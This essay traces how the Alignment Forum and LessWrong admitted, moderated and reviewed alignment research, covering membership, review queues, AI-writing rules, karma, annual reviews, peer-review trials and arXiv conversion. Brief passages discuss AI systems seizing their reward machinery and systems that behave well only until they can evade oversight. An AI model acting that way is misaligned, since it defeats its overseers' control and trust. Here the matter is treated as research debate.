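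An administrator apologised and said that parts of the experience were confusing. The site already let the main author of a promoted post answer comments, but the team had forgotten to let co-authors do so. The administrator promised to fix this that night. The team never replied to applications, but used them when it next decided whom to invite. Anyone could get a question answered within about a day through a chat button in the corner of the page. The student had not known what the button was for, and Shen had switched his off years earlier and forgotten about it. Shen had instead used Facebook to message a team member who did little work on the Forum and took his messages for casual conversation.

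On the first concern, the administrator said that almost every researcher the team consulted before the launch would have refused to join an open forum, because most open forums are so poor. According to the administrator, these researchers valued this one mainly because it was closed. On the second, the administrator answered that most academic discussion is also closed to outsiders, and that few other fields let the public read so much of their discussion or reply to it.

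The third objection was harder to answer, and the administrator gave practical reasons. Many alignment researchers already read LessWrong, while earlier forums for them had usually failed to attract enough people. A separate site would also have needed more programmers and moderators than the team had. In a 2018 poll of people invited to the trial, only one of the 34 who replied thought the link to LessWrong would make them contribute less. This supports the team's decision, but the poll covered only people the team had invited, so it could not measure how many outsiders the link would put off. The administrator accepted that the fourth concern was valid but still thought the connection was worth the risk.

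### Why members were more like curators

The administrator also told the student that members were more like curators than authors. Most people with posts on the Forum were not members. Every member could put other people's posts and comments in front of the whole Forum, so the team admitted only those it trusted to choose well. The student called this "a huge shift in concepts" and asked the team to explain it on the site. Someone filling in the form would naturally think they were asking for permission to post.

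One member, who had occasionally promoted a comment but never anyone else's post, was surprised to be described as a curator. The administrator admitted that "a few users do almost all" of the promoting. The team still had to be careful about whom it admitted, because any member could start promoting large amounts of material. It could have admitted more authors by letting them post but not promote, although researchers who wanted a quiet forum would still have had a reason to object.

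The student asked whether their own record was good enough. The administrator replied that the team had considered it and decided it was not, and that the student would need more highly relevant papers or very good references. But the administrator admitted that the team might have a blind spot about interpretability. That work was easier to publish in ordinary computer science venues than agent foundations work, so the administrators saw less of it. The administrator had recently come to think interpretability was more important, and expected to feel "really silly" about the decision if the policy changed.

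In August 2021 the team publicly explained its standard for membership in *Welcome & FAQ!*. Working on alignment professionally was not enough, even if the work was excellent. The team would probably offer membership only after several existing members were excited about a person's contributions. The best way to become a member was to keep posting good work on LessWrong and take part in discussions that members promoted. The FAQ gave no acceptance rate or examples of successful records, though the student had suggested both. An independent board with representatives from the main alignment organisations oversaw major decisions about the Forum.

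### Was it harder than publishing in a journal?

The administrator thought the Forum was much easier to enter than a journal. An author could post on LessWrong, get replies the same day and ask for the post to be promoted to the Forum, whereas outsiders can rarely comment on a published paper. Becoming a member was more like becoming a journal's editor, and the selection process is opaque at journals too.

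The student, by contrast, had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference and discuss it there than to get a post onto the Forum. Anyone can send a paper to a conference and expect a decision, but the student described posting on LessWrong as "a waiting-and-hoping game".

During the discussion, Shah, whose *Value Learning* had helped launch the Forum, came to agree that outsiders could contribute to it more easily than to academic venues. Until then he had not thought of a LessWrong post as a submission, because nobody seemed to be making a considered decision about each one. He still expected academics to see the Forum as more closed than academic venues. Outsiders had little chance of working out a system that someone as involved as Shah had misunderstood.

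The website added to the confusion. Visitors who had not logged in saw a comment box with a "Submit" button. If they wrote something, pressed the button and logged in as a non-member, the box disappeared and they had no obvious way to recover their text. The administrator called this a terrible experience and promised to fix it. One commenter couldn't see why people were confused when an explanation was always at the top of the front page, but another, a member who read the Forum regularly, had never noticed it. Several people suggested that the site explain the rules when someone tried to comment.

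One of the Forum's designers concluded that the system was clearly not working. The designers had set a high standard for membership but could not say exactly what it was, because it is hard to predict who will contribute well. They had tried to compensate by making membership matter as little as possible. This designer still feared that an open forum would fill up with poor comments and be much harder to close again than to open, but eventually agreed that outsiders needed an easier way in.

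### From complaint to review queue

The administrator at first opposed a submission queue because people might spend dozens of hours on a post before learning that the Forum would not take it. They would receive no comments or votes while they waited, and might resent being turned down. Giving everyone proper feedback would take two or three full-time staff. The team had rejected trial memberships for a similar reason, expecting people to be angry when their trials ended.

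The student replied that authors already got no explanation, so a short one could hardly make them angrier. The student added that if the team promised only one sentence, people would know what to expect. The student also wanted authors to be able to request promotion instead of waiting for someone to notice them. The administrator already handled one or two such requests a month and could have managed ten times as many, but few people knew they could ask.

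The administrator then proposed a system that avoided the main drawback of a queue. Submissions would appear on LessWrong immediately, so authors would get readers and comments whether or not the Forum accepted their work. An administrator would decide within three working days and give a one-sentence reason for any refusal. The team would drop the plan if it proved too much work.

The rules that came into force in August 2021 were almost the same:

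1. A non-member submitted a post or comment directly on the Alignment Forum.
2. The site published it on LessWrong at once, where anyone could discuss it and the author could edit it.
3. The submission also entered the review queue. Administrators watched the response on LessWrong, and took it as a good sign if several members joined the discussion.
4. Within three days, they accepted or rejected it. If they rejected it, they gave a reason of at least one sentence.

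Bloom wrote *AF Non Member Submission Success*, the message that authors saw after submitting. It contained congratulations, an explanation of the deadline and directions to their pending submissions. Authors could still post on LessWrong and wait for someone to promote their work, or ask the team to consider something they had already published there.

The Forum therefore took up the student's two most practical requests, a way to ask and a reason for refusal. The team did not adopt the student's suggestion of a separate channel for new authors, where members could look for work to promote without going to LessWrong. Another commenter wanted members to share the reviewing, as users do on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, but the administrator preferred to have the team do it first and learn what went wrong. One reader pointed out that the announcement's title did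 not mention that non-members could now submit work, and a team member agreed that it should.

Submitting work became easier, but the standard for accepting it stayed high. One commenter on the FAQ described the Forum as a place where researchers could trust that everything would interest them, even if this meant missing some good work. Acceptance did not guarantee that a post was sound.

### What members wanted to read

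The team told authors that an idea was suitable for the Forum if they would bring it up with a colleague in their lab or at a research workshop. The team also reprinted the full results of the 2018 poll on how often early users wanted to see each kind of post.

| Kind of post | Average score |
|---|---|
| New theoretical alignment research | 4.4 |
| New machine-learning research on alignment | 4.2 |
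| Good informal discussion of research methods and assumptions | 4.1 |
| Clearer explanations or summaries of earlier alignment research | 3.7 |
| Formal discussion of interesting topics with a doubtful connection to alignment | 3.5 |
| Good informal discussion of basic questions about advanced AI | 3.3 |
| Interesting technical ideas unrelated to alignment | 2.2 |
| Typical forecasting of advanced AI | 2.2 |

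The users answered as if the Forum had one post a day. A score of 5 meant a third of all posts, 4 meant one post every week or two, 3 meant one every month or two, and 2 meant one every three or four months.

Beginners often wrote explanations or discussed basic questions. Users in the poll ranked both below new research, but still wanted to see an explanation more often than once a month. They were less interested in typical forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive. But the poll was too small and too old to predict what would succeed in 2021. By then, one of the Forum's most highly voted posts was *Are we in an AI overhang?*, which came close to forecasting because it discussed how quickly companies could build much larger AI models.

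### Stricter rules on LessWrong

In 2021, it was harder for a newcomer to get onto the Alignment Forum than to publish on LessWrong. By the spring of 2023, publishing on LessWrong had become harder too. In *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* (2023), Raemon, a member of the team, reported that many new users were arriving to talk about AI without much interest in the site's standards of discussion. From April, moderators had to approve new users' comments before other people could see them. They soon rejected about nine comments a day and found only two or three good enough.

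Raemon compared a first post to a university application. It had to make its main point in the opening sentences, and he advised new users not to start with fiction or a long manifesto. Posts about AI faced a higher standard because there were so many of them. If moderators rejected one, he recommended about 16 hours of background reading and four hours thinking about one unanswered question before trying again. He was happy to lose people who seemed confused and would not do that work.

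He also proposed limiting new users to one comment a day and one post a week until other people voted for their contributions. One commenter wanted the team to test any such limit on past users first, and not to introduce it if it would have stopped people who later became valuable contributors. The eventual limits were three comments a day and one post a week.

A commenter who worked in academia found it "hilarious" that people on LessWrong resented being ignored by universities and companies, yet demanded so much of outsiders. The commenter argued that newcomers might have other useful knowledge, and that LessWrong's own background material was long, scattered and often out of date. A team member replied that a site can explain the basics to newcomers when there are few of them, but not when they threaten to outnumber the regulars. The team had estimated the core readings at more than half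 a million words, though it did not require anyone to finish them. The commenter later apologised for the tone but still thought that LessWrong and the institutions kept people out in the same way, and that each called this elitist only when the other did it.

LessWrong's standards also affected people who cared only about the Alignment Forum, because everything posted there also appeared on LessWrong. One user thought it odd to expect someone to read Yudkowsky's sequences before writing about interpretability. An administrator replied that interpretability researchers would benefit from the material on probability and the philosophy of science, wherever they learned it. The administrator added that the Forum was never meant to be the central place for all alignment discussion, and that it dated from a time when nearly everyone in the field had read the sequences. The administrator now rather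 wished there were another forum for everyone else, and considered renaming the Alignment Forum or even closing it.

That account is hard to reconcile with the 2021 FAQ, where the team described the Forum as "a single online hub" for researchers to discuss all ideas about alignment. The field had grown a great deal since the team first set that aim, and the people running the site may have stopped wanting a single hub. The Forum stayed open, and Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind both sites, still listed it among its projects when asking donors for about $2 million to get through 2026.

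### Rejections in public

In 2023 the LessWrong team began to publish the submissions it rejected. *[New] Rejected Content Section* explained that letting weak posts through would waste many readers' time, but blocking them privately would mean nobody could catch the moderators' mistakes. The public list, which usually gave reasons, let anyone look for good work that moderators had wrongly rejected. The standard reasons included muddled reasoning, beginner-level material about AI and not mentioning earlier discussion of the same point. Authors could contest a decision by writing to the team, or raise it in an open thread.

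The team thought this should make beginners less nervous, since a private note from a moderator hurts less than downvotes from a crowd. It advised them to start with something short. One reader who looked through the list found an article in Chinese and a post by someone who heard voices at night, and came away with more respect for the moderators. The reader also thought some of the beginners' questions and fiction would have been fine in small numbers.

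Rejected authors could still find the process baffling. One newcomer, who had proposed a way to measure alignment, was first told that the post was too simple and then, after adding detail, that it was too complex. A moderator who had not read the post closely enough to judge the idea then told them that no version was likely to be accepted as a first post. After the newcomer raised the matter in an open thread, the moderators banned them. On the EA Forum, the newcomer complained of gatekeeping and an echo chamber, and wondered how many others had been treated the same way. A reader replied that the post was too scattered to follow. The moderators may well have been right about the post, but the newcomer never learned whether the idea was any good.

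Established users complained too. LessWrong's *LW moderation* page lists an April 2024 question, with 83 comments, about a recent run of bans, and a long May 2026 essay about one user's ban.

### AI-written submissions in 2026

By 2026, AI chatbots were directing people to post on LessWrong, and moderators had to screen out large amounts of machine-written text. That year the team announced new rules in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. Authors had to put any text that a language model had written or substantially revised into a marked block, normally with the model's name. They did not have to mark light corrections, code or text they had written themselves after using a model for research. The team reasoned that readers want to know what the author thinks, and that an author may be unable to defend a sentence a machine wrote.

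Software rejected posts that looked too much like unmarked AI writing. The team made the software stricter and applied it to approved users as well as new ones. It admitted that it had previously enforced its rules fairly consistently on newcomers but "very inconsistently on existing users". The general standard for a first post did not change, and the team warned newcomers that it would probably reject a first post made up mostly of blocks marked as AI writing.

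One new member read the moderators' notes on rejected posts to learn what to avoid, and was surprised by how often they suspected AI writing. In *A letter to the Editor*, the member supported the rule on AI writing but worried about borderline cases. One such case came from Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who often dictated a draft, had a language model tidy it in his own style and then edited the result. By his reading, the rules would have required him to label several of his most popular posts, including a guide to becoming an interpretability researcher, and he feared the label would lead readers to skip them. The team replied that dictated text with light editing needed no label, and that its software would not have flagged any of the posts he named. Authors who were unsure could ask the team to check a draft before publishing.

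## How votes, comments and reviews judged the quality of posts

Authors published on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum without waiting for peer review. Readers voted and commented, mostly within days, and LessWrong's moderators featured a few posts they admired. More than a year later, users could nominate, review and vote on the best posts from a given year. A few researchers also tried to organise something closer to academic peer review.

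### Karma, comments and curation

Karma was the quickest of these checks, but it showed only how much readers had liked a post, not why. Votes from users with more karma counted for more, so people whose own posts had been popular had extra influence over what others saw. This limited how much uninformed newcomers could distort the scores, but it may also have made it harder for unfamiliar views to get noticed.

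One critic complained that people usually voted before reading past the title, and that a post got nearly all its attention in its first few days, whereas a good paper keeps gaining citations. The critic wanted the Alignment Forum to rank posts by structured reviews and by how often later posts linked to them. Habryka, who led the team, agreed that things were not working well and admitted he had neglected the Forum's design for quite a while.

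Comments could point out a specific mistake, as they did with Wache's explanation of factored sets, but only if someone cared enough to write one. In February 2021, Adam Shimi (2021) asked in *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review* which posts deserved a closer look, and several people suggested their own neglected work. One had never received any feedback on a post about communication and preferences. Another could not tell whether readers had ignored a proposed method because they disagreed with it or found it obvious. A third said that readers of a post he had co-written kept asking why he thought quantum computing would help with alignment, although the post explained why it would not.

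Shimi wanted to use the Forum as his main source of feedback, but once he had published something there, he felt awkward about sending it to people who already read the site. So he collected comments in private first and published as late as he could.

When moderators featured a post, they sometimes explained why. The staff member who featured Wache's post described which parts had helped and which were still unclear. An explanation like this is far more informative than a vote, but it is one person's opinion, usually formed soon after publication.

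### The annual review

LessWrong's annual review gave people time to find out whether a post had been useful. *Vote in the LessWrong review!* described the review's two aims as improving the community's long-term feedback and establishing which of the site's ideas were best. According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, the review of 2022's posts began in December 2023 and had four steps.

1. For two weeks, users cast preliminary votes on any of the 5,330 posts from 2022. They nominated 579.
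2. For the next month, they could review the 363 posts that had at least two of these votes. In *The LessWrong 2022 Review*, the team suggested questions for reviewers, such as how the post had changed what they did, whether its claims were accurate, and whether they could test any part of it.
3. The 168 posts with at least one review went to a final vote. Voters had to at least skim the reviews first.
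4. The team published the results for all voters and for those with at least 1,000 karma, and used them to choose the posts for a "best of" sequence.

In the final vote, 333 people cast 5,007 votes, or about 30 for each post. Only 59 people had voted in the first annual review, which covered 2018. The 121 voters with at least 1,000 karma cast 56% of the votes. When the team ranked the posts of 2021 for cash prizes, it used a score that gave such users' votes three times the usual weight (*Prizes for the 2021 Review*).

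Different groups of voters preferred different posts. Among posts from 2020, users as a whole ranked microCOVID, a tool for estimating the risk of catching Covid, far ahead of every other post. Alignment Forum users gave a large lead to *Draft Report on AI Timelines*, in which Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when AI might transform the world (*Voting Results for the 2020 Review*). This difference supports the Forum team's decision to count its members' votes separately.

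No published study seems to have compared karma with experts' judgments or with later citations. The annual review allows a rough comparison between karma and LessWrong users' later opinions. The five posts below, all from 2021, have almost the same karma but ranked far apart among the 149 posts in *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*.

| Post | Karma | Place in the review |
|---|---|---|
| *ARC's first technical report: Eliciting Latent Knowledge* | 228 | 4th |
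| *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* | 228 | 8th |
| *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* | 224 | 46th |
| *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* | 222 | 61st |
| *Gravity Turn* | 220 | 111th |

Five posts are too few to measure a correlation, and all five were already popular. Karma can also change after the review. Still, readers choosing among the popular posts of 2021 would have learned little from small differences in karma. The review was not an independent test either, since the people who voted in it also gave out karma.

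Alignment posts did well. The highest-placed one from 2021 was *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which is about how to get an AI system to report honestly what it knows. A log of Ngo and Yudkowsky arguing about the difficulty of alignment came tenth, although the organiser who awarded the prizes found it hard to read. Garrabrant's *Finite Factored Sets* came 24th.

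AI posts took the first six places in the nomination vote for LessWrong's review of 2022 posts, according to *The LessWrong 2022 Review: Review Phase* (RobertM, 2023). Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* came first, and Christiano's reply to it came fourth. The two posts contradict each other on several important points, so a high place cannot have meant that a post was correct. Voters seem to have rewarded posts that many people had needed to think about.

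### What the reviews found

The written reviews were more informative than the ranking. One author reviewed their own explanation of EfficientZero, the Atari-playing program that Yudkowsky had cited against Christiano, and graded the predictions in it. They had expected other programs to learn from much less play within a couple of years, and probably sooner. More than a year later, EfficientZero still held the record, and the author marked the prediction as wrong. Few alignment posts made predictions that anyone could grade this way.

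A reviewer of *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* had entered the field partly through a contest based on it. The reviewer wrote that the post had taught them how ARC's researchers think, but that it resembled a paper without an introduction or discussion. Many readers had not understood whether solving the problem would solve alignment as a whole, or what else alignment would require. Another reviewer checked a claim in Wentworth's post on the biology of ageing that the effects of certain drugs wear off quickly, and cited a study in which the effects of one short course lasted at least seven months.

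Some reviews described how a post had affected the reviewer. Habryka wrote that Yudkowsky's arguments with other researchers had made him regret two years of support for parts of the field. He thought that many people's jobs and funding depended on Yudkowsky's arguments being wrong, which made it hard for the field to take them seriously. His review is evidence of one influential reader's views and does not settle who was right.

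The annual review could also prompt people to share objections they had kept to themselves. One commenter in *Reviews 2020* had long thought that a well-known argument about an idealised method of prediction overlooked some major objections, but had never written them down until the review gave them a reason to.

Reviewing took a lot of work, so Raemon paid people for it. By the time he published *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*, he had awarded $4,425, usually $50 for a review that gave some reasons and $100 for a serious attempt to evaluate a post. He was willing to pay up to $1,000 for a very thorough review, but nobody wrote one during the review phase.

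### A trial of peer review

Shimi had asked for suggestions because he was starting a peer-review project with Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret. They noticed that people, themselves included, mostly commented on posts close to their own research or used the comments to develop their own ideas. They wanted to review many posts in depth, ask authors and readers whether the reviews had helped, and eventually write guidelines for an official process. Members of the LessWrong team supported the project, but it was unofficial.

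Wentworth saw a danger in reviewing everything this way. Many posts were early attempts to find the right concepts, and he thought people had to be able to discuss them before working out the details. But he also thought that authors who were confident in an idea should be able to ask others to try to refute it, and that readers should trust the posts that withstood this. He offered five of his own posts for such review. This division seems sensible, because a referee's objections to a half-formed idea may only stop its author from sharing the next one.

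#### Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute

The first review was of a March 2021 post by Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote about AI forecasting. Cotra's report had estimated a 50% chance that developers with 2020 knowledge could build transformative AI if they had 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more computing power, or a trillion times as much. Kokotajlo asked readers to imagine that this much power appeared by magic, and described five things people could do with it. He thought the chance was much higher than 50%. By his calculation, someone who raised it to 80% but accepted the rest of Cotra's model should expect transformative AI by the late 2030s.

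Shimi, Collman and Perret found several places where Kokotajlo relied on other people's work without explaining it. For example, he imagined a far larger successor to GPT-3 but left readers to look elsewhere for reasons to expect it to do well at the tasks he had in mind. The reviewers also objected that the post mattered only if people could get 12 more orders of magnitude of compute quickly.

Kokotajlo replied in the comments on *Review of Fun with 12 OOMs of Compute* that he had not made that assumption and did not believe it. Shimi reread the post and found that he had misread a sentence saying that most of the probability should lie "by" a certain amount of computing power. He had taken "by" to mean "at".

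Shimi still had an objection. He compared the argument to learning that someone could build a thing for a trillion dollars, which is no reason to think that anyone could build it for a million. Kokotajlo answered that when new evidence rules out some possibilities, the others should all become more likely in proportion. Take a reader who begins with the probabilities in the first row of this table, which are only an illustration:

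| | 6 OOMs or fewer are enough | 7 to 12 are needed | More than 12 are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading the post | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| After, with every remaining possibility scaled up equally | 16% | 64% | 20% |
| After, if the post has no bearing on the first column | 10% | 70% | 20% |

Kokotajlo thought the reader should move to something like the second row, and so expect powerful AI sooner. Another commenter used two fair coins to show why this does not always follow. A player scores 1 if the first coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the player scores 2 if the second coin lands heads and 3 if it lands tails. The chances of scoring 1, 2 and 3 are therefore 50%, 25% and 25%. Learning that the second coin landed heads rules out a score of 3. Scaling up the other two chances in proportion would give 67% and 33%, but the right answer is 50% each, because the second coin has no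 effect on the first.

Kokotajlo pointed out that the news also rules out half the ways of scoring 1, so the usual method works if one lists the cases in enough detail. That is correct but doesn't settle which cases his post had ruled out. The commenter thought AI would arrive very early mainly if existing methods combined in some unexpected way. The post's examples were barely relevant to that, so they raised their figure for the first column only slightly. Kokotajlo said the view made a fair amount of sense, though he still thought anyone who gave 80% for 12 orders of magnitude should give at least 25% for six.

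This was a better discussion than most papers get. The peer reviewers had made an error, Kokotajlo corrected it in public, and the two sides then found the assumption they disagreed about. But few people read that far. When Raemon recommended the peer review nearly two years later, he quoted a passage that seemed to Kokotajlo to repeat the original mistake, and Raemon admitted that he had not read enough of the exchange. Kokotajlo was dismayed that several intelligent readers had missed his main point and wondered what he had done wrong. He accepted a different criticism from another reviewer, nostalgebraist, that his five examples described how much computing power would be used but not what it would produce.

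In the annual review's final vote, Kokotajlo's post came eighth and the peer review of it came 144th out of 149.

#### Learning Normativity

Perret wrote the second review, which covered Demski's proposal that AI systems should learn norms the way people learn a language. A child learns to speak well without a complete set of rules or a perfectly reliable teacher. Demski wanted a system that could likewise treat all feedback as fallible, including feedback about how to interpret feedback.

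Perret questioned the example, arguing that language has no single ideal of correct use for a system to approach, since journalists and novelists follow different norms and even readers of one genre disagree. He also thought that a technical passage near the end belonged in a separate post, and that Demski had not explained why safety depended on the proposal, although a later post did. Still, he found it a thought-provoking description of a difficult set of problems. These comments could help an author improve a draft, but they would be less useful to an outsider deciding whether the research was worth funding, because the reviewers treated the proposal as a list of open problems and did not expect it to solve them.

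### Why peer review did not become routine

One reader warned the reviewers that public criticism could frighten authors away, because their friends would read it, whereas reviews at academic venues are usually private. Before writing the first two reviews, Shimi's group had asked people whether they wanted one. The group agreed that it should at least notify authors in future, but the reader thought it should ask permission every time.

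The field still had no regular process for reviewing work when Habryka asked researchers to assess alignment posts from 2021 for that year's annual review. He said many people, including Shah and Buck Shlegeris, had told him they wanted more reviewing. He hesitated to set up anything official because researchers did not yet agree on what good work looked like. Users had nominated 88 alignment posts, and he hoped the top ten would get serious attention, since others might build on them.

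Shah replied that he was not optimistic, and Shlegeris agreed. Shah had often complained that alignment posts were confused or stated things without arguing for them, but he did not expect reviewers from the same community to catch errors the authors had missed. He wanted someone to check the details, and predicted that reviewers would instead repeat old disagreements about which research was worth doing. He also doubted that typical commenters knew enough machine learning to judge a technical paper.

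Another commenter objected that reviewers need not be better than authors, as long as they make different mistakes. Shah accepted the point but kept his prediction. He already gave authors feedback in private, usually on papers, and thought that making it public might take ten times as much work, because he would have to write for strangers and meet a higher standard. This probably best explains why so little reviewing took place in public. The people best able to do it were busy, and helping an author with a private note took much less work.

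Seb Farquhar, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with those who thought private feedback was enough. He expected people to seek too little criticism from outside their own circle because they find it uncomfortable. He worried that alignment researchers were forming cliques that felt good about their own work and ignored everyone else's concerns. He did not think existing venues could solve the problem, because they had few reviewers who knew the subject and considered four months a good turnaround. A LessWrong post could get a reply the same day. Farquhar was considering a journal that would pay for careful reviews and return the first ones within two weeks.

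By 2026 another group was planning such a journal. *An Alignment Journal* named Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, who had helped catalogue the field's research in 2020, as its managing editors. They wanted to publish theoretical work that needed closer checking than a blog post gets but was unlikely to suit a machine-learning conference. *An Alignment Journal Features and Policies* described feedback on online forums as "extremely uneven", with little deep expert review except for the most popular work. The journal planned to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 a paper and have one of them write a public summary of each accepted paper's strengths and weaknesses. A trial at a 2025 conference cost about $850 a paper. At that price, reviewing the 88 alignment posts from 2021 that users nominated would have cost about $75,000.

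### A common inference about reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner challenged a common view on the forum. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, and training strengthens whatever led to a high reward. Many people had inferred from this that a capable enough system would come to pursue reward itself, and might seize control of the machinery that provides it.

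Turner objected that reward is a tool for changing the system, which need not end up pursuing reward. For example, a program rewarded for picking up coins may learn to look for coins rather than for reward. Anyone who predicts that it will pursue reward has to explain how training would produce that goal.

Training might still produce a system that wants reward, because one that understood its training and wanted reward would also score well. Turner's argument shows that this outcome does not follow from the definition of reinforcement learning, not that it is unlikely. How likely it is depends on what real systems learn.

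Turner's post came fifth in the nomination vote for 2022. An author could therefore challenge a popular assumption without an editor's permission and reach most of the field, which counts in the forum's favour. But people had already used the assumption in many posts without having to defend it.

### Were the early claims too hard to test?

Matthew Barnett, who had joined LessWrong's discussions of alignment in 2019, later accused people there of forgetting what they once thought the alignment problem was. His example was a 2019 blog post about household robots by Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov. They wrote that a designer who tells a robot to clean a room can easily forget to tell it not to break the vases. They said they were not discussing the separate problem of robots failing in unfamiliar situations.

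Barnett imagined a robot, built by 2029, that cleaned well, broke nothing and let its owner switch it off. He thought an honest reader of the 2019 post would have to call this substantial progress on alignment. But he expected many people on LessWrong to reply that this had never been the hard part, and that the real problems would begin only with systems far more intelligent than people. If they could always say this, no evidence from weaker systems would count against their view.

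One commenter answered with two examples from the archive. In an old discussion of a method for protecting vases, a critic had warned that it might help with cleaning robots but fail for very intelligent systems. A 2019 list of about 30 sources of AI risk mentioned the vase problem in only one entry. Barnett replied that the critic had been asking for methods that would keep working as systems improved, not calling the robot problem unimportant. He also noted that the entry was third on the list.

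Shah conceded part of the charge. When he entered the field in late 2017, he thought the task was to write down the right utility function, which he now considered clearly wrong. *Value Learning* came largely from this change of mind, though he probably kept worrying about the issue until about mid-2019. He also warned against reading too much into posts and papers written for machine-learning researchers, because authors often left out their real reasons. Reviewers might reject a paper for mentioning very advanced AI, and he had heard of one who recommended rejecting a paper for that reason despite finding it technically sound.

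Christiano said he had expected AI systems to understand what people would approve of long before they became catastrophically dangerous. His main worries had been systems whose plans were too complicated for people to judge, and systems that behaved well only until they could get away with misbehaving. He admitted to one large mistake, expecting developers to rely much more on reinforcement learning over long tasks than they did. Barnett agreed that Christiano's record looked better than most, but thought his more hopeful views had never spread as widely on LessWrong as the alarming ones.

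Barnett's complaint fairly describes how people argued, but it is less fair to particular researchers, as he partly acknowledged. His strongest example was also a guess about how others would react to a robot that did not yet exist. Ordinary peer review would not have settled the matter either, because referees rarely ask authors to state what would change their minds ten years later. Christiano could check his views most precisely against some forecasts he had made and shared in autumn 2018. In one, he gave a 7.5% chance that training on short tasks would produce transformative AI by 2028.

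## From forum post to research paper, and the charge of insularity

By 2022, alignment researchers published much of their work on the Alignment Forum and on arXiv, a free online archive where scientists post papers, usually before peer review. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) measured how the work was divided between the two.

In March 2022 the team copied every post on the Alignment Forum except event notices, 2,138 in all. For arXiv, they started from Riedel and Deibel's 2020 bibliography and added newer papers by hand, for a total of 707. Output had grown from fewer than 20 items a year in 2017 to more than 400. Most authors had written fewer than five items, but six people, including Garrabrant, Demski, Wentworth and Christiano, had each written more than 60. A few papers had over 60 authors, but forum posts had one author or a small team,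 partly because the forum did not let all its users credit co-authors until 2019.

The team then used software to sort everything into five groups by subject. Theoretical work, including agent foundations and the study of human values, was mostly on the forum, while applied work on language models and on systems that learn by trial and error was mostly on arXiv. The theory also came from fewer people. The five most prolific authors in the group on the foundations of alignment appear 444 times across its 988 items, while the top five in the group on language models and similar tools appear 75 times across 593. The team concluded that research on foundations was poorly connected to applied work and remained insular.

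These figures are not directly comparable, because the team included nearly every forum post, however short, but selected the papers individually. The division also depends on what counts as alignment. For example, the two most prolific authors in the group on trial-and-error learning were Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel, who are best known for teaching robots new skills.

The first count seemed to show arXiv papers falling steeply after 2019 while forum posts kept rising, as if researchers were giving up on papers. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their collection was incomplete, since they had started from a 2020 bibliography and added to it cautiously. They trained a program to distinguish alignment papers from the other papers that alignment papers cited, ran it on arXiv's AI section, and added the 4,621 papers that scored above a cutoff. With these included, papers had increased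 about as fast as posts. Given one paper of each kind, the program would rank the alignment paper higher only about three-quarters of the time, compared with half by guessing. The correction is good evidence that the fall came from how the team collected papers, but 4,621 is a poor estimate of how many they had missed.

### Putting a post on arXiv

In August 2022 an alignment researcher argued on the forum that many of its posts should also be on arXiv. More people would read them there, including people outside the alignment community who might build on the work or point out mistakes. Citations would then bring more readers and further citations. Peer-reviewed publication would help further but took much more effort. The researcher thought that most LessWrong posts did not belong on arXiv, and that posting there was most useful for work meant for a wider audience than LessWrong's.

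The researcher suggested that submitting to arXiv could be as easy as making a PDF and might take less than an hour. First-time authors sometimes needed an endorsement from someone who had already published there, though an academic email address could be enough. A mathematician with 28 papers on arXiv said submitting usually took him under 15 minutes.

Other commenters thought this was too optimistic. One suggested that a post that took less than 300 hours of work probably did not belong on arXiv. The commenter warned that arXiv's moderators had told some professors they would probably reject work at the level of a Stanford undergraduate team project, and that most people's first research project would not be good enough. Moderators also expected papers to be laid out like conference papers. A LessWrong developer had nearly finished a tool for turning posts into academic-looking PDFs, but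 the same commenter doubted that automatic conversion would work and did not want to annoy the moderators.

Two people who had turned a post about why researchers work on agent foundations into a paper gave the most precise account of the time it took. Writing the post had probably taken less than 20 hours, not counting reading done for another project. Converting it took the main author 89 logged hours and the co-author another 20 to 60. Much of that time went on extra text, diagrams and citations. The co-author thought these improved the work, but saw no such value in making the style more scholarly or adjusting margins. In total the paper took perhaps 130 to 170 hours, and arXiv's moderators accepted it even though that was less than the 300-hour rule called for.

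The same co-author had earlier helped turn Garrabrant's post on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure when people aim for it, into a paper. That conversion took about 100 hours. Other researchers cited the paper seven times in its first year and about 50 times after that. Google had not yet recorded any citations of the agent foundations paper, which was about a year old. A newcomer could therefore spend several weeks on a conversion without knowing whether anyone new would read the result.

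### The grokking analysis

Neel Nanda's best-known post shows how hard it could be to turn a forum post into a paper, and what doing so could achieve. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022), posted that August, explained how a small neural network had learned to add. Nanda had left Anthropic a few months earlier and had been "poking around at some independent research" (Nanda, *Interlude*).

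The network did "clock" arithmetic, in which numbers start again after reaching a limit. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 7 = 4. Nanda's clock had 113 numbers, which makes 12,769 possible sums, and he trained the network on 30% of them. It soon got those sums right but failed on the rest. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, it abruptly learned to do nearly all the others. Researchers at OpenAI had discovered this effect and named it grokking.

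Nanda wanted to know what the network was doing when it answered correctly, and found that it had invented a method based on circles:

1. It treats each number as an angle, like a position on a clock face, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine.
2. It combines the two angles using a rule from school trigonometry, cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, and a similar rule for sines. Going more than once around the circle does no harm, because on a clock with 113 marks, 120 is in the same place as 7.
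3. It tests every possible answer *c* by taking the cosine of the angle for *a* + *b* − *c*. If *c* is right, the angle is zero and the cosine is 1, the highest possible value.

A single circle would not work well, because the right answer would score 1 and the number next to it 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles at once, and counting up by one moves 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 marks, depending on the circle. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and the number next to it scores about −2.

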